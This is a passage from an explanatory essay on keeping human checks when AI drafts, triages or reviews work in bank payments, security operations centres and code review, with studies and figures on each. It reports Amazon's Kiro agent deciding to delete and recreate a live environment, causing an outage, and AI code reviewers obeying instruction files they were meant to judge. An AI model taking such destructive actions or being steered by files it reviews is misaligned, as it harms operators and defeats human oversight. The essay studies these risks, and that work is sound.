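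This was not an isolated lapse. Gandel and Franklin report that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. A near miss occurs when a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses this large were unusual among American banks. Banks don't have to report them, though, so nobody can properly compare banks across the industry. The count also leaves out the errors that Citi's checkers caught before processing, so we can't use it to calculate the checkers' miss rate.

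### What the rules require

Several supervisors write the division of power into their rules. Guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), as summarised by ComplianceOnline, says that no single member of staff should have permission to control a complete transaction flow. MAS issued further guidance after inspecting banks' payment operations. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues guidance to enhance banks’ operational controls in payments*, it told banks to apply least privilege and segregation of duties, and to control access to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It also called for proper procedures for when SWIFT is unavailable. The $81 trillion error shows why back-up arrangements need attention, since staff using them are working with unfamiliar tools.

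Malta's financial regulator names the four-eyes principle in its framework. Mondaq's *What is the four eyes principle* explains that the principle applies to crypto-asset firms as well as traditional financial institutions.

NIST leaves more to the organisation. Control AC-5 in its catalogue requires the organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and to set up access rights to match, but it does not list those duties. A bank that merged two roles could therefore comply on paper by leaving them off its list, so the reasons behind the list matter as much as the access settings.

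American bank regulators also have guidance on how banks should develop, test and monitor the models they use, and revised it in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the new version jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, which includes language-model assistants, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

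Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other kinds of AI. But the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

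*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) similarly note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that even the most mature form of risk management has excluded these systems.

But the exclusion doesn't give a bank permission to merge its makers and checkers. Model-risk guidance addresses whether a model works well enough for its purpose, and a bank's duty to divide control over money doesn't depend on that guidance. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a passage in which the agencies also expect a bank's own governance to set suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. So a bank that wants to let an AI agent approve payments has no detailed federal model-risk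 standard to test the agent against, but it still has to explain who could misuse the agent.

### Money-laundering alerts and customer checks

Reviews of possible money laundering serve both purposes of having a second person. Monitoring software flags unusual activity, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. Typically, a junior analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who studies the customer's history. A compliance officer then decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

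Most alert review is tiered escalation, in which later reviewers contribute skill. A language model could gather the account history, search for news about the customer and draft the case, so one analyst could handle an alert from start to finish. A junior analyst could often close an alert alone even before this, so merging the roles removes little protection from those cases. Merging matters more for alerts that the junior analyst would have escalated, because an investigator who takes a bribe to bury such a case has to worry about the colleague who sent it, and merging removes that check.

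Another division keeps the banker who earns fees from a customer away from that customer's alerts. A bank can keep this division even if it merges its tiers of analysts. It should also prevent that banker, and anyone who reports to them, from changing the AI's instructions or the threshold at which it closes alerts, because they could use either change to protect the customer without handling the alerts themselves.

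The 2026 guidance covers a statistical model that scores an alert, but not a language model that reads the file and recommends closing the same alert. A simple fixed rule that raised the alert may not count as a model. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to systems that detect money laundering. A bank that tests the scoring model thoroughly could therefore overlook the language model, which has more influence on the analyst's decision.

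Checks on new customers divide in a similar way. An assistant can read identity documents, trace who owns a company and suggest a risk rating, and one person may be able to review all of that. But the decision to accept a risky customer should stay with someone whose pay doesn't depend on it, even if the assistant's risk ratings are very accurate, because the salesperson who found the customer may gain from approval.

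### The case for merging, and a reply

Second checks are expensive. If bank staff enter 10,000 payments a day by hand and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 333 hours a day, the full-time work of about 44 people. They also delay payments, and a supplier waiting for money gains nothing if the approver signs without thinking. Both Citi cases suggest that adding approvers can add very little accuracy. The nurses' double checks and the experiments on social loafing suggest something similar.

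Citi told Estrada that the $81 trillion episode supported its efforts to eliminate manual processes and automate controls. The bank did not say it would use AI for this, and ordinary software may be enough for much of the work. Still, a manager could reasonably question paying for a human check that missed an error of that size.

Another, more awkward argument for merging is that a checker who approves everything without looking does not really force a thief to collude. The maker can enter a false payment and rely on the checker to approve it out of habit. Such a check may therefore provide little protection against either fraud or mistakes.

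I think the best reply is to split the checker's job and keep a second person only for the part that needs one. An AI that neither employee controls can compare every payment with its documents. The software can still require a second login to release the money, but the second person would concentrate on payments to new suppliers, changes to bank details and large amounts, and read a random sample of the rest.

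Sampling works better against repeated theft than against a single theft. If the checker carefully reads a random 5% of routine payments, and a thief can't predict which ones, the checker has a 79% chance of reading at least one of 30 small false payments but only a 5% chance of reading a single one. Because a single theft can so easily be missed, the checker should read every large payment and sample only the small ones, where one theft does limited damage. With 5% sampling, the routine checks in the earlier example would take about 17 hours a day instead of 333, plus the time needed to check the riskier payments.

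This arrangement could be stronger than the old one. Maker–checker control fails when the two people collude, but an AI that monitors all payments might notice that the same two employees keep approving unusual transfers to one account. This helps only if neither employee can alter the AI and its warnings go to someone else.

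## Merging the tiers of a security operations centre

Security alerts, like money-laundering alerts, pass from junior to senior staff mainly because the senior staff know more. Software in a security operations centre monitors records from computers, email systems and network equipment, and raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone has to identify the ones that are not.

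### One alert through three tiers

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a computer in the accounts department sends a large amount of encrypted data to an address outside the company. A thief may be copying files, or the computer may be running its nightly backup.

A tier 1 analyst triages the alert by looking up the outside address, finding out who uses the computer and searching the logs for related activity. They close the alert if a backup explains the transfer and escalate it otherwise. A tier 2 analyst then investigates what happened on the computer before the transfer, who was logged in, and whether other machines contacted the same address. If this reveals an intrusion, tier 3 specialists analyse the malware, disconnect the affected machines and remove the attacker's access. Centres divide the work differently, and in a small one the same person may cover two tiers.

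At each hand-off, a more skilled analyst, who may also know the network better, reads the evidence afresh. But the alert waits in a queue while the attacker may still be at work, and the first analyst may leave a seemingly unimportant detail out of the notes. Crowley (2026) notes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that organisations often pay an outside firm to do first-line triage and escalate alerts to the organisation's own staff. The outside analysts are less likely to know the organisation's routines, such as when the accounts department runs its backups.

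The most serious weakness is that nobody may ever look again at an alert that tier 1 has closed. Let t be the share of attacks that tier 1 closes, and s the share of escalated attacks that the later tiers dismiss. Then:

escape rate = t + (1 − t)·s

If tier 1 wrongly closes 20% of attacks and the later tiers dismiss 5% of the rest, 24% of attacks are missed. Perfect senior analysts would only reduce this to 20%. Unlike a second reader in breast screening, a senior analyst gets no chance to challenge a junior analyst's decision to clear a case. The higher tiers filter out false alarms, so junior analysts can escalate doubtful cases freely. But the higher tiers can catch an attack that tier 1 closed only if it sets off another alert, as attacks often do.

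Merging tiers therefore puts less error detection at risk than merging two independent readers does. An assistant that investigated every alert properly could even catch attacks that a hurried junior analyst would dismiss.

### Target: a warning that reached the right people

Escalating an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In November 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware that copied customers' card details at the tills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, describes several missed warnings.

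Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November the attackers installed more malware to move the stolen data out, and a separate FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts about the same server. The FireEye system raised more alerts when the attackers updated this malware on 2 and 3 December, as data began to leave Target's network. It could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers had taken details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

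According to the Star Tribune, Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that some of the activity had reached the security operations centre and that security officials had evaluated it. They did not stop the attack. One possible reason, according to the Senate report, is that the FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary". Staff could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many false alarms.

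An assistant might have helped by pointing out that two separate products had flagged the same server within days. It could also have treated the generic alert as noise because analysts had closed many similar ones, and in either case someone would still have had to act.

### The same alert with an assistant

When an assistant investigates the 2 a.m. transfer, it looks up the address, identifies the computer's user, searches the logs and writes a one-page account. It reports that the address belongs to a well-known cloud provider, that it found no sign of malware, and that the transfer was probably a backup. One analyst reads this, agrees and closes the alert. The alert doesn't wait in a queue between tiers, and the assistant may have run searches that a junior analyst would not have known how to run.

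But the analyst now starts from the assistant's account instead of the alert. If the assistant searched the wrong hour of the logs, the analyst reads that there was no sign of malware and can discover the mistake only by checking the search. Adding a tier 2 analyst who reads the same page wouldn't necessarily help. Attackers can also influence some of the data the assistant reads. Security staff raised this risk unprompted in interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

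The assistant can also raise false alarms. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the company's normal routines. These alerts waste time, but a person still sees them. The interviewees worried more about missed attacks, and rated over-reliance on the model as the greatest risk they discussed.

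### Alerts that no person sees

Some products close alerts without showing them to an analyst. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails that staff report as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money). It closes those it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to analysts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this arrangement for Microsoft with 167 outside security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails.

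One group of analysts worked unaided, a second saw the agent's verdicts and brief explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. Everyone had to read every email, including those the agent would normally close. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing verdicts and substituting plausible explanations.

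Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, while unaided analysts missed 17% of them. Seeing the verdict did not significantly change how often analysts accepted the agent's false alarms. Readers in Taib and colleagues' mammography study were also more vulnerable to the AI's misses than to its false alarms.

Bono concludes that having analysts read the emails the agent clears has little benefit, since they will probably agree with it. But in the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the planted misses. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent finds 96 of these while raising 24 false alarms. It then clears 880 emails, including 24 malicious ones that nobody would catch if the agent closed them all without review. At the rates in the trial, analysts who saw the verdicts would catch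 about 13 of the 24, and unaided analysts about 20.

Reading 880 emails to find 13 may still be a poor use of time, and checking a sample would be much quicker. The trial may also overstate what people would catch, because Bono planted the errors in emails the agent had judged correctly. The emails it really misses are probably harder for people too.

In Microsoft's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. The figure falls to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious, the agent finds 80% of those, and 80% of its flags are correct. About four-fifths of the gain came from analysts not reading the emails the agent cleared.

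The combined process caught 70% of malicious emails when the agent found only 80% of them, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

### How well an assistant investigates

Judging an alert is easier when someone has already found the relevant evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that had to find the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded network activity containing a known attack and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents could search the logs before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert.

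Five common agent designs missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. Often an agent searched for related activity, found nothing and closed the alert for that reason, although it might have searched for the wrong thing. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts. The agents also gathered no more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody would check a closed alert again.

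Asking an agent to review its own conclusion made its decisions less accurate. One such design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and reversed 132. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it in a separate context, and a third decides between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can send the case back for more searches. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that were related to the attack.

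The improvement suggests that separating the roles can help even when AI fills every role. But Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, mostly while the attacker was scanning for weaknesses. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining greater control of a machine, so the test provides little evidence about the later, more dangerous stages. Missing one of many scanning alerts also matters less than missing the only sign of a theft.

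The results look much better when the test supplies the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, recognised every real attack and 46 of 50 false alarms. The two tests used different data, so comparing them can't prove that searching for evidence is the weak point. Still, a centre should test an assistant on the whole investigation, because an assistant that scores well on prepared cases could still be poor at finding evidence.

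### Speed and accuracy in working centres

Much of the evidence on speed comes from vendors. A 2023 Microsoft trial of its own assistant, summarised in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), found that novices with the assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The participants knew whether they had it. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a later Microsoft study of live operations, found that three months after adopting the assistant, centres resolved incidents 30% faster than a comparison group. The adopters may have been improving in other ways at the same time.

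*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more independent account, although the researchers built the assistant they studied. Two doctoral researchers spent 14 months as tier 1 analysts in a university's security operations centre. They created an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report, then let experienced colleagues use it on real alerts. The assistant ran on fairly small language models inside the university.

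Six analysts used the assistant on the 108 alerts that Banstola and colleagues examined. They kept some or all of its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The study's counts imply this breakdown:

| Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst judged it less serious | Analyst judged it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
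| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

The analysts did not accept all of the assistant's output. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as benign, 15 involved a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use this tool, but the assistant lacked that information. They also refused at first to rely on the assistant's written findings, and began using it much more once it attached screenshots of the original sources. When it invented a suspicious web address, an analyst caught the mistake by asking where the address had come from.

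The analysts never overturned any of the assistant's 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, but nobody independently rechecked the cases, so the study can't show whether any attacks were missed. On 26 alerts, the analysts also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but later readers would see a firmer conclusion than the assistant had reached.

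The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the only figures for working without it were their own recollections. One analyst had estimated that a routine alert took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. With the assistant, the same analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes. The measured times include interruptions, so the saving could be larger, but analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

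People may stop checking carefully once a tool becomes routine. A manager predicted to Thurner and colleagues that people who find the model reliable will skip the review once, then again, until the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Near the end of Banstola and colleagues' study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", meaning the assistant.

### Are the tiers disappearing?

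AI is already common in these centres, but there is little sign that it has abolished their tiers. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 practitioners, 79% said they used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% said these were a defined part of their centre's work. Crowley expects a new role for generalist analysts with strong AI skills, but says hiring data doesn't show it yet.

D3 Security's *The SOC Rebuild Index* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the change is already happening. The company, which sells AI for security operations, read 665 American job postings in August 2026. About 11% described building, operating or checking AI-driven security work, and engineering jobs outnumbered analyst jobs by about three to one. But 67% of the postings did not mention AI. A single month's postings can't show whether analyst jobs are declining, and neither source directly measures how many centres have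 merged their tiers.

The postings do suggest that few jobs are open to juniors, since only 39 of the 665 (5.9%) were entry-level. AI is probably not the only reason, because a 2024 study that D3 Security also cites found that 31% of organisations had no entry-level security staff.

A centre can also keep its tiers but change the work they do. D3 Security found that 7AI, which sells AI security agents, employs analysts at three levels to check the agents' investigations, with juniors escalating to seniors. Hubbard leaves open whether teams will shrink.

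### Tier 1 as a training ground

Tier 1 is also where analysts learn the basics they need for tier 2, according to SecuritySenses' *The new-age SOC analyst in 2026*. An analyst who closes hundreds of harmless alerts learns what normal activity looks like on that network, which is the knowledge the university's analysts had and the assistant lacked.

The university's managers gave the assistant only to analysts they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. This precaution was sensible, but it depends on analysts having worked without the assistant during those months. A centre that gives the assistant to everyone from the first day may soon have nobody who learned to investigate unaided.

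An experiment with software developers suggests that this could matter. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose findings Bodkin and colleagues quote, randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not finish significantly faster. Some ways of using AI, such as asking it for explanations, preserved learning.

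The result applies better to new analysts, who, like the participants, have to learn unfamiliar systems and work out why something went wrong, than to experienced ones, who already have those skills. The experiment also used a short task, whereas junior analysts have months to learn and colleagues to ask. Microsoft's trial with novices doesn't contradict this result, because people can perform better with an assistant while learning less from the work.

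Experts can lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

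That is a large drop, but the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of it. Finding a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from piecing together an intrusion from logs. The closest parallel is probably a senior analyst who has to search the logs without help, perhaps because the assistant has failed or an attacker has compromised it. A centre therefore has reason to test whether its analysts can still search unaided, but it can't use the study's figures to predict how much worse they would be.

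The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how language models affect junior staff. One analyst feared a generation that could not work without the models. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which would be a problem if, as others believed, models help juniors most. But a security chief whose company had built a training assistant said that new staff now learned the job much faster, and an engineer said that juniors could ask a model questions instead of interrupting senior colleagues.

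Whether juniors learn from an assistant may therefore depend on whether they use it to understand an investigation or to avoid doing one. A centre could have them investigate some alerts alone and write down a verdict on each before reading the assistant's account. This would give up some of the time the assistant saves, but the juniors would get practice and managers would find out what juniors can do unaided.

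## When one developer directs, reviews and approves AI-written code

In software development, an AI agent often writes the code that needs checking, whereas an assistant in a security operations centre investigates activity that somebody else caused. One developer can ask for a change, read what the agent produces and approve it without any colleague looking at the code.

### How a change gets approved

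Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges a customer twice. A developer finds the fault, edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request showing the lines that would change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe the usual next steps. The developer or a tool chooses one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The developer replies to the comments or revises the code, and the reviewers approve the change, reject it or wait for another version.

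The service that hosts the code can refuse to merge a change until enough people other than the author have approved it. It can also cancel the approval if the author adds more code afterwards. Otherwise, someone could get a harmless version approved and then add harmful code.

A reviewer has to understand a change to judge it, and Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which reviewers said understanding the change was their main difficulty. They also cite evidence that code had fewer defects after release when more people reviewed it, although this may be because well-run projects tend to have both more reviewers and fewer defects.

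### One person, two names on the record

If a developer has an agent write a change and then reviews it, the record still lists an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. Suppose the shop wanted refunds only for customers who had complained, but the developer told the agent to refund every duplicate charge. The agent's code will follow the wrong instruction, and the developer will probably approve it because it does what they asked.

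GitHub doesn't count that approval when the agent is Copilot, so someone else still has to approve the change. For a project that requires one approval, the table shows how this rule combines with Copilot's ability to approve changes.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People involved | Enough to merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | A colleague | Two | Yes |
| Copilot, at a developer's request | A colleague | Two | Yes |
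| Copilot, at a developer's request | The same developer | One | No |
| A developer | Copilot, if administrators allow it | One | Yes |
| Copilot, at a developer's request | Copilot | One | GitHub's announcement doesn't say |

A developer can also have an agent write code on their own computer and submit it under their own name, in which case GitHub treats the developer as the author. If the project lets Copilot approve changes, the code can then be merged with no other person involved. The developer could not have approved the same code if Copilot had opened the pull request, so a team could lose its second human reviewer just by changing which tool opens its pull requests.

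When a colleague approves Copilot's work, two people are involved, but they may not both have read the code. If the developer who asked for the change didn't read it, the colleague may be the only person who did.

GitHub has also relaxed an earlier check on Copilot's work. Projects often have workflows, which are scripts that test or release code and may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the changes and pressed a button. GitHub advises particular care with changes to the workflow files. But waiting for a person slows the agent down, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the check off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). If they do, code that nobody has read can run with whatever access the workflow has, even if a person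 must still approve the code before it is merged.

Security standards differ on whether a second person is necessary. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, lets a company review its own software by hand or with automated tools. If the review is manual, someone other than the original author must do it, and management must approve the result before release. People could disagree about whether a developer who instructed an agent is the author of the agent's code. SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is stricter. The highest level of its rules for source code requires two authorised people to agree to each change to a protected version, so one developer working with an agent would not meet the requirement.

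### How often people still review AI-written code

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

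People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight instead of each change. This is probably because a minority of contributors submit many AI-written changes and get fewer of them reviewed, while a typical contributor's AI-written code gets reviewed about as often as anyone's.

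Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% at the lowest point. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the recent figure was around 40%, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects were in the data. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume, so some may not have used AI.

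A review can also become less thorough without disappearing. By June 2026, reviewers left 46% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on code with no sign of AI use, and 36% as many on AI-written code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different sets of changes. AI-written code may also be wordier or have fewer small faults, either of which would lower the number of comments per line.

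The comparison between AI and non-AI code is also less clear because many developers don't disclose that they used AI. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of changes by the end of the period they studied, so the true share is at least that high.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked more directly at developers who check their own agents' work. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine the code. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. But whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the researchers count that developer as a reviewer or as the author. Statistics about human review of AI-written code are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they use.

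Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. A study they cite found that individual reviewers became less careful over time, approving more and commenting less. Both findings could be right if more changes are reviewed but each review gets less attention, which would also fit the fall in comments per line.

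### When one product writes and reviews

An AI agent's code may also get its first review from a tool made by the same company. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents up to April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In about 84% of those cases, a review came from the same product that had written the code.

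How often a product reviewed its own pull requests varied greatly. Among pull requests that had an AI review, Copilot reviewed nearly all of its own, while a different product reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's. The data end before September 2026, so Copilot's reviews could not yet count as approvals.

Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products, so by this measure it didn't appear to go easier on its own work. Much of the difference came from a few pull requests with many comments, though, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also couldn't tell whether the comments were correct, whether a person reviewed the same change, or which model each product used. Two products may run on the same model and so share many of its errors.

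### What AI reviewers contribute

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. It counted how often developers adopted a reviewer's ready-made replacement code. The last two rows are derived from the first two.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
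| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted | About 14,500 | About 14,600 |
| Not adopted | About 11,200 | About 73,400 |

Developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, although the AI reviewers' adoption rate was far lower. Developers had to read and reject the AI reviewers' other 73,400 suggestions, or else ignore them. A developer who gets used to ignoring suggestions may also ignore an important one.

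Whether developers adopt a suggestion is an imperfect measure of its quality. A human reviewer can often hold up a change until the author agrees, so authors may accept some human suggestions just to get approval. The AI suggestions that developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did, which could make later work harder.

People also used reviews to understand the code, which the AI rarely did. Over 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they reviewed code written by agents. A question like this can reveal that the whole change rests on a misunderstanding. A developer who directs an agent and is the only reviewer of its work is unlikely to ask it, because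 they already believe they know why the change is there.

### Rules that no test can check

Some files in pull requests now contain instructions for AI agents instead of code. An AGENTS.md file, for instance, might tell an agent which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A careless line can affect everything an agent later does in the project, and automated tests can't show whether a rule is sensible.

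Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 71.9% of them, no reviewer, human or AI, raised a specific concern about the instructions. Often the instructions were part of a larger change and reviewers commented only on the rest. The figure may overstate the neglect, since a reviewer who read the instructions carefully and found nothing wrong would raise no concern. But the sample excluded pull requests on which nobody but the author had commented, so the true share could be higher.

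Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the full repositories for 446 of these pull requests and checked how many of 1,912 valid concerns they raised. The best reviewer raised 3.9%, the worst 1.3%, and all three together 6.9%. They mostly missed questions of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist at all. In one case the instructions mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and an AI reviewer praised them for describing the folders correctly.

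No second group of people reviewed the same files, so the study can't show how many of these concerns another person would have raised, and two careful people might notice quite different things. The AI reviewers used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Still, 3.9% is very low, and the missed concerns were not mostly trivial. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, although the researchers had partly used authors' responses to decide which concerns were valid.

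The results don't apply to ordinary code, where AI reviewers do much better. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools flagged 20% to 32% of the known concerns and four tools together flagged 41.5%. In another benchmark, the best tool scored 73% to 77%.

In several cases, an AI reviewer followed the rules in an instruction file that it was supposed to be judging. A developer who can edit such a file may therefore be able to influence the reviewer of their own code. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes can limit which files it may approve, and they would be wise to exclude instruction files.

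### What reviewers say about the work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy reviewing loads, and surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. They asked how reviewing had changed since AI began helping people write code.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| A change was too large | 60% | 13% |
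| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |

Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who struggle with reviews may have been keener to respond. Not everything they reported had got worse. For example, they reported fewer cases in which authors failed to act on their comments, and no clear change in how often they found problems that the author should have caught.

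The second row of the table is especially relevant here because a colleague normally reviews a change after its author has thought it through. If the author passes on an agent's work without understanding it, the colleague's review is no longer a second check. One interviewee, describing attempts to coach an author's agent through review comments, complained of "zero responsibility on the authors".

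Reviewers also lose a clue about how carefully to read. They used to spend less time reviewing changes from a colleague whose code usually worked. Now they often can't tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or read, and one interviewee felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

AI can help reviewers as well as authors. Among survey respondents, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the number of changes, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to use it. Faster reviewing may not ease the pressure on reviewers if the same tools also produce more code to review.

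### Amazon: an agent with its operator's permissions

An agent that can act on a running system can change it without a pull request. In December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped working. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of that report.

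In the newspaper's account, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with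 AI tools.

The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but they agree that someone had more access than they should have had. Amazon also says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon has a point that the access was dangerous whoever used it. But an agent can use a permission that its operator has forgotten about or would hesitate to use, so giving it all of a person's permissions can let a previously harmless mistake cause an outage. A rule about approving pull requests would not have helped if the agent could change the live system directly.

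A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting Amazon had prepared the note for. The Decoder, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change.

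Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

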